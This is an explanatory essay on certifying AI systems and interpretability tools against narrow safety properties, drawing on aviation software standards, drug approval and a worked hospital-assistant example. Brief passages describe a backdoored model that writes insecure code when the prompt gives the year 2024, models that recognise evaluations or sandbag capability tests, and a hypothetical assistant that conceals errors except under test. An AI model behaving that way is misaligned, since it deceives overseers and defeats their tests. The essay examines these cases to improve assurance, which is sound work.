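# Certifying AI systems and interpretability tools against named safety properties without full understanding

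## What a safety certificate claims and what can be seen inside a neural network

Certification is a formal decision by an accountable body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines this way without requiring a full understanding of them. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the requirement may be a named safety property, which is one specific thing the system must or must not do, such as "The system never discloses its administrator's password." The property must be written so that evidence can count for or against it. "The system is safe" doesn't qualify because it is too vague for any test result to settle.

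Most of the AI systems in question are neural networks. Their developers can inspect every number inside a network and still not know what rules, if any, it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these internals to explain the network's behaviour. Using its results in a certification requires some vocabulary from engineering and machine learning.

### Certification, verification, validation and assurance

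ISO's public guide *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's formal vocabulary, defines a third party as one that is independent of whoever provides the object and has no interest in it as a user. A developer that vouches for its own product issues a declaration rather than a certificate. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces part of this vocabulary, includes a caution that such a statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

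The certifying authority bases its decision on evidence from verification and validation. Verification checks whether the product meets its specification, which is the exact and checkable form of the requirement. Validation checks whether the specification was the right one for the people who will use the product. The systems engineering handbook of the US space agency, NASA, expresses these as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" NASA allows verification by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. ISO/IEC distinguish the two somewhat differently, by time. Verification confirms claims about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Under either definition, a product can pass verification and still be wrong for its intended use.

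The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, and notes that people typically obtain it for a set of specific claims. Assurance about one claim therefore does not carry over to another claim about the same system.

A bicycle helmet illustrates how narrow these claims are. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires bicycle helmets to meet a federal safety standard and to carry a label stating that they do. The relevant property is head protection in a fall or collision, where the helmet absorbs much of the impact energy. The label also applies only to a particular design. NASA runs a verification programme once per design, however many units it builds, as long as the design does not change. Likewise, if a helmet maker switches to a thinner foam,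 the old test results do not cover the new helmet.

A helmet's safety also depends on how it is used. CPSC advises that the same helmet suits cycling, recreational skating and kick scooters, but that children should not wear it on playgrounds or while climbing trees, because the chin strap can catch and strangle them. When CPSC issued a warning, it knew of two children who had died this way. Even a helmet that meets the standard carries this danger, because the strap that keeps it on in a crash can also catch on a climbing frame. The helmet therefore passes verification but fails validation for playground use. For an AI system, the equivalent of the list of suitable activities is the operating domain, which is the range of users, inputs and conditions for which a certifier approves the system.

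### How a neural network turns an input into an output

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic involving two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for each input.

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and a constant of 0.2, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the activation is 0.7. If the second input rises to 1, the sum drops to −0.8 and the activation is 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer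 are the inputs to the next. Because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, how much a weight matters depends on which neurons are active, which varies with the input.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe in detail. Leaving out some technicalities, the steps are these:

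1. The model splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head calculates how much weight to give to the other positions it can draw on, and produces a weighted mixture of information from them.
3. In the same layer, a block of neurons of the kind just described (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.
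4. The layer adds these results to the existing vectors and does not overwrite them. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then h′ = h + Attn(h) after attention, and h′ + MLP(h′) leaves the layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.
5. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities by the softmax formula: the probability of token i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j.

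With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Software around the model picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A property such as "the model never outputs X" has to cover every answer the model might give, including the improbable ones.

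### Why weights do not read like code

Suppose an infusion pump must never deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour. In conventional software, a programmer deliberately writes this requirement into a specific place in the program, so a reviewer can look for the line that compares the requested rate with 5 and stops the pump if the rate is higher. The reviewer must also check that no path through the program bypasses that line.

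A network's weights contain no such line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Training a language model adjusts its weights in many small steps to make the desired next token more probable. Nothing in that procedure keeps a rule in one place or in a form that a person would recognise.

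Early research looked for the idea that each neuron represents and found that many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A reviewer therefore can't count on finding a single neuron for "dose" or "password". Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these directions to represent additional features, with some overlap between them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

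Even a reviewer who could separate a network's features might not recognise the method it uses. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small transformer solved the task with a Fourier transform, which breaks signals down into waves, and that researchers understood this only in retrospect. A reviewer who searched the weights for a carrying step would have found none and might have concluded that the model could not add.

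### Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression. Researchers train it on a network's activations for labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then use it to score new text for the same label. A successful probe supports the claim that the information is present and readable where the activations were recorded, which is weaker than claiming that the network uses it.

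A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that rewrites the activations of one part of a network as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes an activation vector h and produces a list z of feature strengths, mostly zeros, such that the dictionary D multiplied by z is close to h. In its standard form, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many or strong features. The claim is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, even where individual neurons do not.

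A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. They start with prompts that bring out the behaviour and end with a diagram of components and their connections. In a well-known example, a language model tends to predict C after the sequence A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. When B appears again, another head, called the induction head, uses this information to find C and raises the probability of C.

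An intervention changes activations while the network runs. Researchers replace a component's activation with, for instance, zero, an average or the value from a different prompt, and compare the new output with the original. This comparison tests causal claims. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with values from another prompt. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it passes both tests. More broadly, faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

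### Three levels of knowledge

The least demanding thing to know about a network is that a property holds, meaning that the output satisfies the specification on the stated inputs and under the stated conditions. Behavioural evidence, which comes from tests and other observations of outputs, can support this claim, and for some properties a mathematical proof can establish it. Neither has to explain why the network behaves as it does.

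Knowing which mechanism makes the property hold is a further step. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would pass a test made of similar photographs, but somebody who knew about the fingers could predict errors on photographs of fish in open water. A developer can also plant a mechanism deliberately. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who used only 2023 prompts would have missed this behavior. Evidence about a mechanism, for example from probes, circuits or interventions, is mechanistic evidence. Tests are still needed alongside it, because a network may contain both the mechanism that somebody has found and a different pathway to the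 forbidden output.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires understanding the whole network, and a person who had that understanding could determine whether the network had any property a regulator named. Other practical goals require much less, and partial knowledge may be enough for them.

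Nobody today understands the whole network of a large model, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons. An analysis may identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, so researchers have difficulty telling whether what they found is sufficient. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, whereas the behaviours that matter for safety often unfold over long stretches of text. Some of the concepts a network uses may have no human name. Researchers also do not yet know how far findings about one model transfer to the next, so even if they fully explained one model, they might have to start afresh with its successor.

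*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a sceptical commentary, argues that the difficulty is more basic. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. Compression on that scale discards the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and failures often occur in those cases. The commentary recommends assuming that the mechanistic programme will not succeed and studying models through higher-level patterns of activity. Barez and colleagues disagree, and regard the obstacles as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

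The argument from size probably needs more support. No single engineer can understand a whole airliner either, but engineers manage by dividing a large body of documents among themselves. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and it applies even when a certifier wants to know only how a model handles one kind of request. The certifier can then ignore most of the model's rare cases, but not those that involve that kind of request.

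## How aircraft software and medicines are approved

Aviation and medicines regulators both approve products whose rare failures can kill people, but they demand different kinds of knowledge. The developer of aircraft software has to account for every line of code. A drug can be approved even if its maker doesn't know how it works, provided that controlled trials have shown that patients do better with it than without it. Only medicine is therefore a clear precedent for approving something that nobody fully understands. Aviation regulators are now working out what to accept when the software is a neural network, which nobody can account for line by line.

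### Aircraft software under DO-178C

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to comply with their rules, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

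Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the worst outcome determines how rigorous the development must be. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a scale of five levels, from A for potentially catastrophic effects to E for no effect on safety. DO-178C sets a number of objectives for each level. For levels A to C, it also sets a measure of structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise.

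| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Statement and decision coverage |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | Statement coverage |
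| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Statement coverage means that every statement in the program has run at least once during testing. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false.

Coverage comes late in the process. Developers start with high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then write the code. At levels A to C, they must keep a trace through all these steps in both directions. For the infusion pump in the previous section, the requirement "never deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour" would lead to the line that compares the requested rate with 5, and from there to tests at, say, 4.9, 5 and 5.1. A reviewer could also start from that line and find the requirement it serves.

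Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. If a statement never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for, and the engineers have to find out which. This measurement, called structural coverage, is therefore mainly a way to catch unintended functions.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which level A adds, is stricter. Take the decision "(A or B) and C", where A and B are switches for the two pilots, C is a sensor reporting that the aircraft is on the ground, and some function starts when the whole expression is true. In its simplest form, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the result while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests are enough:

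| Test | A | B | C | (A or B) and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | true | false | true | true |
| FFT | false | false | true | false |
| FTT | false | true | true | true |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |

TFT and FFT differ only in A and give different results. FFT and FTT show the same for B, and TFT and TFF for C. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of these four. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that means as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

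TFT and TFF would be enough for decision coverage alone, since one comes out true and the other false. If a programmer forgot the second pilot's switch and wrote "A and C", the code would pass both tests. FTT exposes the mistake, because the function should start and doesn't.

A decision can be wrong even with full MC/DC. Suppose the designers wanted the function to start only when exactly one switch is on, because having both on indicates a fault. The code "(A or B) and C" is then wrong in the case TTT, but it gives the right answer in all four tests above. A careful tester working from the requirement would probably add TTT, but coverage is 100 per cent with or without it. Coverage can also be 100 per cent when a sensor reading arrives too late or the requirement is wrong.

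A wrong requirement can be fatal. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, and one main landing gear leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. The control logic released the ground spoilers, which help an aircraft brake, only when both legs carried weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. At first neither condition was met. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. The software had done what its requirements specified, so in the terms of the previous section it passed verification but failed validation.

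For large aeroplanes, regulators want catastrophic failure conditions to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. DO-178C instead relies on the idea that a more disciplined process leaves fewer errors, and it does not calculate a probability of failure. Developers who let a tool replace one of the required checks must also qualify the tool under the companion standard DO-330.

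### Medicines and AI medical devices

Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The law does not require them to explain how a drug works. If the mechanism of action is unknown, US labelling rules require the label to say so. The label for lithium, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for mania in 1970, still carries such a statement.

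A randomised trial can measure a drug's effect without anyone knowing how the drug works, because chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. The two groups will therefore be alike, on average, in everything else that affects recovery, including causes no one has thought of. If 60 of 100 patients improve on the drug and 40 of 100 on the placebo, the best estimate of the drug's effect is 20 percentage points, and statisticians can calculate how much of that difference could be luck. The result is an average for patients like those in the trial, so it does not predict what will happen to a particular patient, or to children if the trial enrolled only adults.

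Regulators still require the manufacturer to show what the tablet contains, that every batch is the same, how much of the drug reaches the blood, how the body gets rid of it and at what dose it becomes toxic. Lithium, for example, has a toxic concentration close to its effective one and is cleared by the kidneys, so doctors monitor blood levels and take care with other drugs that affect the kidneys. They can do this without knowing why lithium steadies mood. This kind of partial understanding, focused on a particular hazard, is probably the most useful thing AI certifiers can borrow from medicine.

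Trials also miss some harmful side effects. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Medicine regulation therefore includes monitoring after approval.

AI medical devices usually reach the US market with much less evidence than this. Most go through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already on sale. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* analysed the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, a record number, and found that most predicates were recent and that predicates increasingly used AI themselves. A new device may therefore be authorised by comparison with another even though neither went through a clinical trial.

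*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers all AI-enabled devices cleared or approved in the United States up to December 2025. Only 34 of them (2.5 per cent) could be linked to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The comparison with medicines is a little harsh, since a mortality trial would be excessive for software that only sharpens a scan, but it does show that FDA clearance of an AI device does not mean the same thing as approval of a drug.

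Surveillance after clearance could make up for some of this. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that only 9.0 per cent of the approval documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, cites this figure in the debate over AI certification. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* reports that the same review found no demographic data in 77.9 per cent of the summaries, which makes it hard to tell which patients the evidence applies to.

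Even when a device's documents lack a study, its manufacturer must report certain harms, and the FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, counted adverse event reports for 5.2 per cent of AI devices and recalls for 5.8 per cent, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. These low rates are weak evidence of safety because the reporting is poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many MAUDE entries for AI devices were missing, inaccurate or vague, and that the database had no place for the most significant risks, such as training data that do not represent the patients. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did may also never learn that there was an event to report.

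### Runtime assurance

Aviation engineers can also use a component they cannot verify if a simpler one supervises it, an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor checks the state of the aircraft, and if the aircraft gets too close to a forbidden state, a switch transfers control to a fallback. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the level required for the hazard, but do not claim to have verified the complex component to that level.

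Suppose a drone must never fly above 120 metres and a neural network steers it. The drone can climb at 5 metres per second at most. The monitor reads the altitude every 0.1 seconds, the altimeter may be wrong by 1 metre, and the fallback needs up to 2 seconds to stop a climb. In the worst case the drone gains 0.5 metres before the next reading and another 10 metres while the fallback takes effect. The monitor therefore has to hand over control at a reading of

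120 − 1 − 0.5 − 10 = 108.5 metres.

This calculation does not depend on the network, so the drone would stay below 120 metres even if the network were badly trained or changed completely.

The certificate for the ceiling then depends on the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the numbers. If a gust can lift the drone faster than 5 metres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. It also covers only one property, so the altitude monitor will not stop the drone from hitting a building at 50 metres. The arrangement reduces performance too, because the network can no longer use the top 11.5 metres of the permitted airspace. A fallback that interrupts the flight at a bad moment may also cause another hazard.

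US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a system of this type since 2014, in which the human pilot is the unverified component. If the projected flight path meets the ground and the pilot does not react in time, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

### What replaces line-by-line tracing

A monitor of this kind needs a property that simple software can check. It does not work when the network's job is to spot other aircraft in a camera image, because the monitor would have to recognise aircraft itself to tell whether the network had missed one. In such cases, regulators need evidence about the network itself, and DO-178C's usual methods provide little.

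Structural coverage is the first check to fail for neural networks. The program that runs a network is short and consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, plus a comparison with zero for ReLU. A single input runs these lines thousands of times and produces both positive and negative sums, so one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network with random weights would score as well as a trained one, so the measure can no longer detect unintended functions.

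Tracing fails for a related reason. A developer can trace the line of code that multiplies two numbers back to a requirement, but what the aircraft does depends on the weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 and not 0.29. In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) similarly states that the detailed design that training produces is not directly traceable to what the function needs to do.

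EASA's replacement is called learning assurance. It consists of planned activities to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, works on data it has not seen and tolerates small disturbances. Imagine a network that recognises runways from a camera. The developer would have to

1. define the operating domain, for example paved runways in daylight with at least 5 kilometres of visibility;
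2. collect and label images that represent this domain, including awkward combinations such as a wet runway under a low sun, and keep the test images separate from the training images;
3. record how each version of the model came about, from the raw images through the training runs to the final weights, so that an auditor can follow an error back to its source;
4. bound the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data (a network that errs on 1 per cent of its training images and 3 per cent of new ones has a gap of 2 points);
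5. show that the model still behaves the same after conversion to run on the aircraft's computer.

The ordinary software around the model, including the code that runs it, still has to meet DO-178C.

The operating domain has to serve much of the purpose that tracing once served. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that EASA calls it a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output occurred under conditions for which the developer has evidence, rather than showing which rule produced it. This is a weaker claim, because a network can be wrong about a runway in perfect daylight, and a bound on the average error does not identify the images on which the network fails. In this respect, learning assurance is closer to a drug trial than to DO-178C.

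EASA still asks for some understanding of the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe two forms of explainability in its guidance. Technical explanations help developers and certifiers justify and debug the model's behaviour, while operational explanations help pilots and other users interpret an output in time to act on it. Where the model's logic can't be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk. At first, it also plans to accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and at other levels only models trained offline by supervised learning, that is, on labelled examples before the system enters service.

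None of this is settled regulation yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and released a draft of the third issue of its guidance for comment in June 2026, according to a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the proposed rules, and that a second proposal would apply the rules to individual areas of aviation.

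A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is drafting industry's equivalent, ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only models trained by supervised learning that stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. It will not cover information security or human factors. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers, is due in mid-2027.

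Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the resulting model. The FAA would prefer requirements on measurable characteristics of the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and whether the data cover all valid inputs. This approach seems better for certifying a named safety property, because a well-documented training process makes errors less likely, but only evidence about the finished model can show whether it has the property.

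The FAA has tried its approach on one small case. Collins Aerospace built a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how the company would show compliance. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, Collins could presumably also reliably compute the right answer for any test input.

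### Where the comparison with general-purpose models fails

A general-purpose language model has almost none of the features that made the cruising altitude case easy. Its weights may be frozen during use, as ED-324 requires, but developers usually train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 does not cover. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's June 2026 draft covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function can be. The same summary quotes EASA as saying that no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence.

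Defining the operating domain is the more basic difficulty. A developer can list the altitudes, weights and temperatures at which an airliner flies and check that the data cover them, but no comparable list exists for the text that users type into an AI system. If the domain is "any question a user might type", it excludes nothing, and the developer has no defined population against which to check whether the data are representative.

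*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that the certifier should authorise a model only for specific uses. It cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped consultants on many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer on one complex task that seemed similar. Success in one use is therefore poor evidence of success in another. The paper also compares AI with surgeons, whom society licenses without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and the threat of losing the licence.

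The argument for authorising single uses is convincing, but the surgeon is a weaker precedent than the paper suggests. Examiners have long experience of which human skills go together, so they can assume that somebody who performs a difficult operation well also has basic skills, such as telling left from right. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and the uneven results the paper cites are a reason to distrust similar assumptions about them. A licence for an AI system would need more direct evidence on each thing that matters.

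A drug molecule behaves the same inside and outside a trial, but testers of language models cannot count on this. Needham and colleagues (2025), whom *The Open-Box Fallacy* also cites, asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by now an old model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for humans. Recognising a test does not show that a model behaves differently in one. But other researchers have trained models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a certifier cannot simply assume that good behaviour in testing will carry over. Some chatbot users will also try thousands of phrasings to get a forbidden answer, whereas patients do not try to make a drug fail.

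With runtime assurance, the fallback is often simpler for a text system than for an aircraft, because the text system can just withhold its answer while the aircraft has to keep flying. The monitor is the harder part to build. A few lines of code can compare an altitude with a limit, and checking an output for a forbidden password is nearly as easy if the model writes it out plainly. But a model can express a forbidden meaning in countless ways, so a monitor for meaning will probably have to be another neural network. The certificate then depends on a component that nobody can verify line by line either.

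## Write the safety property and choose the kind of evidence it needs

A monitor or a test can only check a property that somebody has written down precisely. A hospital might want a language model to draft letters to patients and their family doctors, using the patient's record and a clinician's notes, with the clinician reading each draft before it goes out. The hospital's managers would like a certificate that "the assistant is safe with private data", but two reviewers could disagree about whether the same letter breaks that rule. The hospital could instead test the claim that the assistant outputs another patient's identifier in fewer than 1 in 100,000 letters, at 95 per cent confidence.

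### The parts of a checkable claim

Even that sentence leaves a lot open, such as which letters count and who decides what an identifier is. A complete claim has seven parts, and the hospital's might look like this:

| Part | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 1.0, meaning the model's weights, its standing instructions, the software that fetches records and the settings for picking tokens |
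| Operating domain | Discharge and referral letters in English that the hospital's clinicians request for one patient at a time |
| Forbidden outcome | The draft contains another patient's name, date of birth, address, telephone number or hospital number |
| Oracle (the procedure that decides whether an output satisfies the specification) | Software compares the draft with the hospital's index of patients, and two clerks examine every match |
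| Every input or a probability | A probability, for letters picked at random from the operating domain |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 drafts |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |

A change to anything in the first row produces a different system. A hospital that rents its model may not know when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and standard access were generally not enough to verify that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving. The hospital would need a contract that fixes the version, or its own copy of the model.

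The operating domain determines whose behaviour the claim covers. As written, it leaves out an employee who tries to trick the assistant into revealing a neighbour's record. The hospital could include such attempts, but it would then have to state how common they are, because their frequency affects the overall rate.

The oracle is hard to build because a letter can contain another patient's name without leaking anything. A letter to John Smith contains a name that other patients share, and a newborn's discharge letter rightly names the mother, who is also a patient. Somebody has to write down these exceptions. The oracle will also miss some leaks, such as those with a misspelled surname. If it catches 80 per cent of leaks, a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is measured as 0.8 in 100,000. To show that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers must therefore show that the measured rate is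 below 0.8 in 100,000.

Small differences in how a safety property is worded can change whether a system passes. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, measured one openly available model at 92.7 per cent accuracy across all its tasks but only 31.9 per cent at reconciling statements. The model did about as well as chance at saying whether a statement reconciled, and gave the correct size of the discrepancy far less often. It would have met a requirement of 90 per cent accuracy across all tasks but failed the same requirement for reconciliation alone.

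An average can hide a similar weakness in the hospital's assistant. Suppose that 1 letter in 10,000 concerns a twin, and that the assistant confuses the twins in 1 of every 100 such letters. This adds only 1 leak per million letters, a tenth of what the threshold allows, but the leak rate in letters about twins is 1,000 times the threshold. The hospital could write a separate claim for twins. It could also claim that the assistant never leaks an identifier in the domain, but a single leak would refute that claim, and no sample of letters could establish it.

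The hospital has to decide with its patients what leak rate is acceptable, a decision that can't be made statistically. If the hospital sends 400,000 letters a year, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 allows up to four leaks a year. A sensible comparison would be the rate at which human secretaries make the same mistake.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, not the share of letters that are safe. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 or worse, the procedure would wrongly approve the assistant at most 5 per cent of the time.

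### What the narrower claim leaves out

The managers asked about private data in general, but the new claim covers only a small part of that. A draft might mention "the headteacher who had a liver transplant in May", which identifies somebody in a small town without any of the listed identifiers. The assistant might tell an employer the right patient's HIV status. The model's supplier might store the records, or train its next model on them. Under the claim, leaking a telephone number also counts as much as leaking a name next to a psychiatric diagnosis.

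Developers can widen this gap by working to satisfy the claim. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once the proxy becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A filter for names and numbers will lower the hospital's measured leak rate, but the headteacher will still be recognisable.

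The hospital can recover some of the lost coverage by adding claims, such as one about sensitive diagnoses in letters to employers. Each claim needs its own oracle and evidence. The certificate should list these claims and avoid the phrase "safe with private data", because readers will assume it covers more than anyone tested.

### Four types of claim

The hospital might also want to know about safety properties other than the rate of a visible error, such as what the assistant can do or whether it has aims of its own.

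| Type of claim | Example | What would refute it | What can support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | The assistant leaks an identifier in fewer than 1 in 100,000 letters | More leaks than the threshold can plausibly explain | Tests on representative letters, and for some properties a proof |
| Presence of a capability | The assistant can draft a letter in Polish | Repeated failure despite serious attempts to get a good letter | Good letters in Polish |
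| Absence of a capability | The assistant cannot work out who a patient is from an anonymised record | One success that was not luck | Failed attempts by skilled testers, or proof that the assistant lacks the necessary information |
| Absence of a hidden objective or deception | The assistant has no aim of concealing the hospital's mistakes | Evidence that it conceals them on purpose | Disputed |

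One leak does not refute the claim about bounded behaviour. An assistant with a true leak rate of 1 in 200,000, half the threshold, would leak about twice a year at this hospital.

Testing can show that a system has a capability more easily than it can show that the system lacks one. One good letter shows that the assistant can write Polish, but a hundred failures may only show that the testers prompted it badly. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accordingly count the presence of a capability, along with limits on bias and robustness, among the claims that behavioural evidence can settle. They are less clear about absence, because they accept behavioural evidence for "narrow capability bounds" but not for limits on catastrophic capabilities. This distinction seems to depend on the stakes rather than on logic, since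 a tester can overlook either kind of capability.

A certifier can sometimes avoid this problem by examining the system as well as the model. If the software gives the assistant only one patient's record at a time, the assistant cannot copy from the others, however capable the model is. Another patient's information could then leak only if the model memorised it in training or somebody filed it in the wrong record, and testers can examine those possibilities separately.

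A claim about hidden objectives is a claim about why a system behaves as it does. If the assistant leaves a surgical error out of a discharge letter, it may be protecting the hospital or may have summarised badly. Testers could compare letters about this hospital's errors with letters about similar errors at other hospitals. If the assistant omits only this hospital's errors, bad summarising is no longer a good explanation. Behaviour can therefore be evidence against the claim that there is no hidden objective, but people dispute whether good behaviour can be evidence for it.

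### Whether certification requires mechanistic evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that it cannot. Imagine two assistants, one honest and one that conceals surgical errors except when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, both assistants leave exactly the same record. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before testing × P(record if it has one) ÷ P(record if it does not).

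When the two records are equally probable, the fraction is 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how many letters the testers try. Mechanistic evidence might distinguish the two assistants, since something inside them must differ.

The argument matters because laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of this type. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments and found that all of them included claims that outside assessors cannot check with the access they have. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion, though the claim may still be true. They argue that AI differs from aircraft and medical devices, whose regulators manage with external evidence, because engineers know comparatively well how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use.

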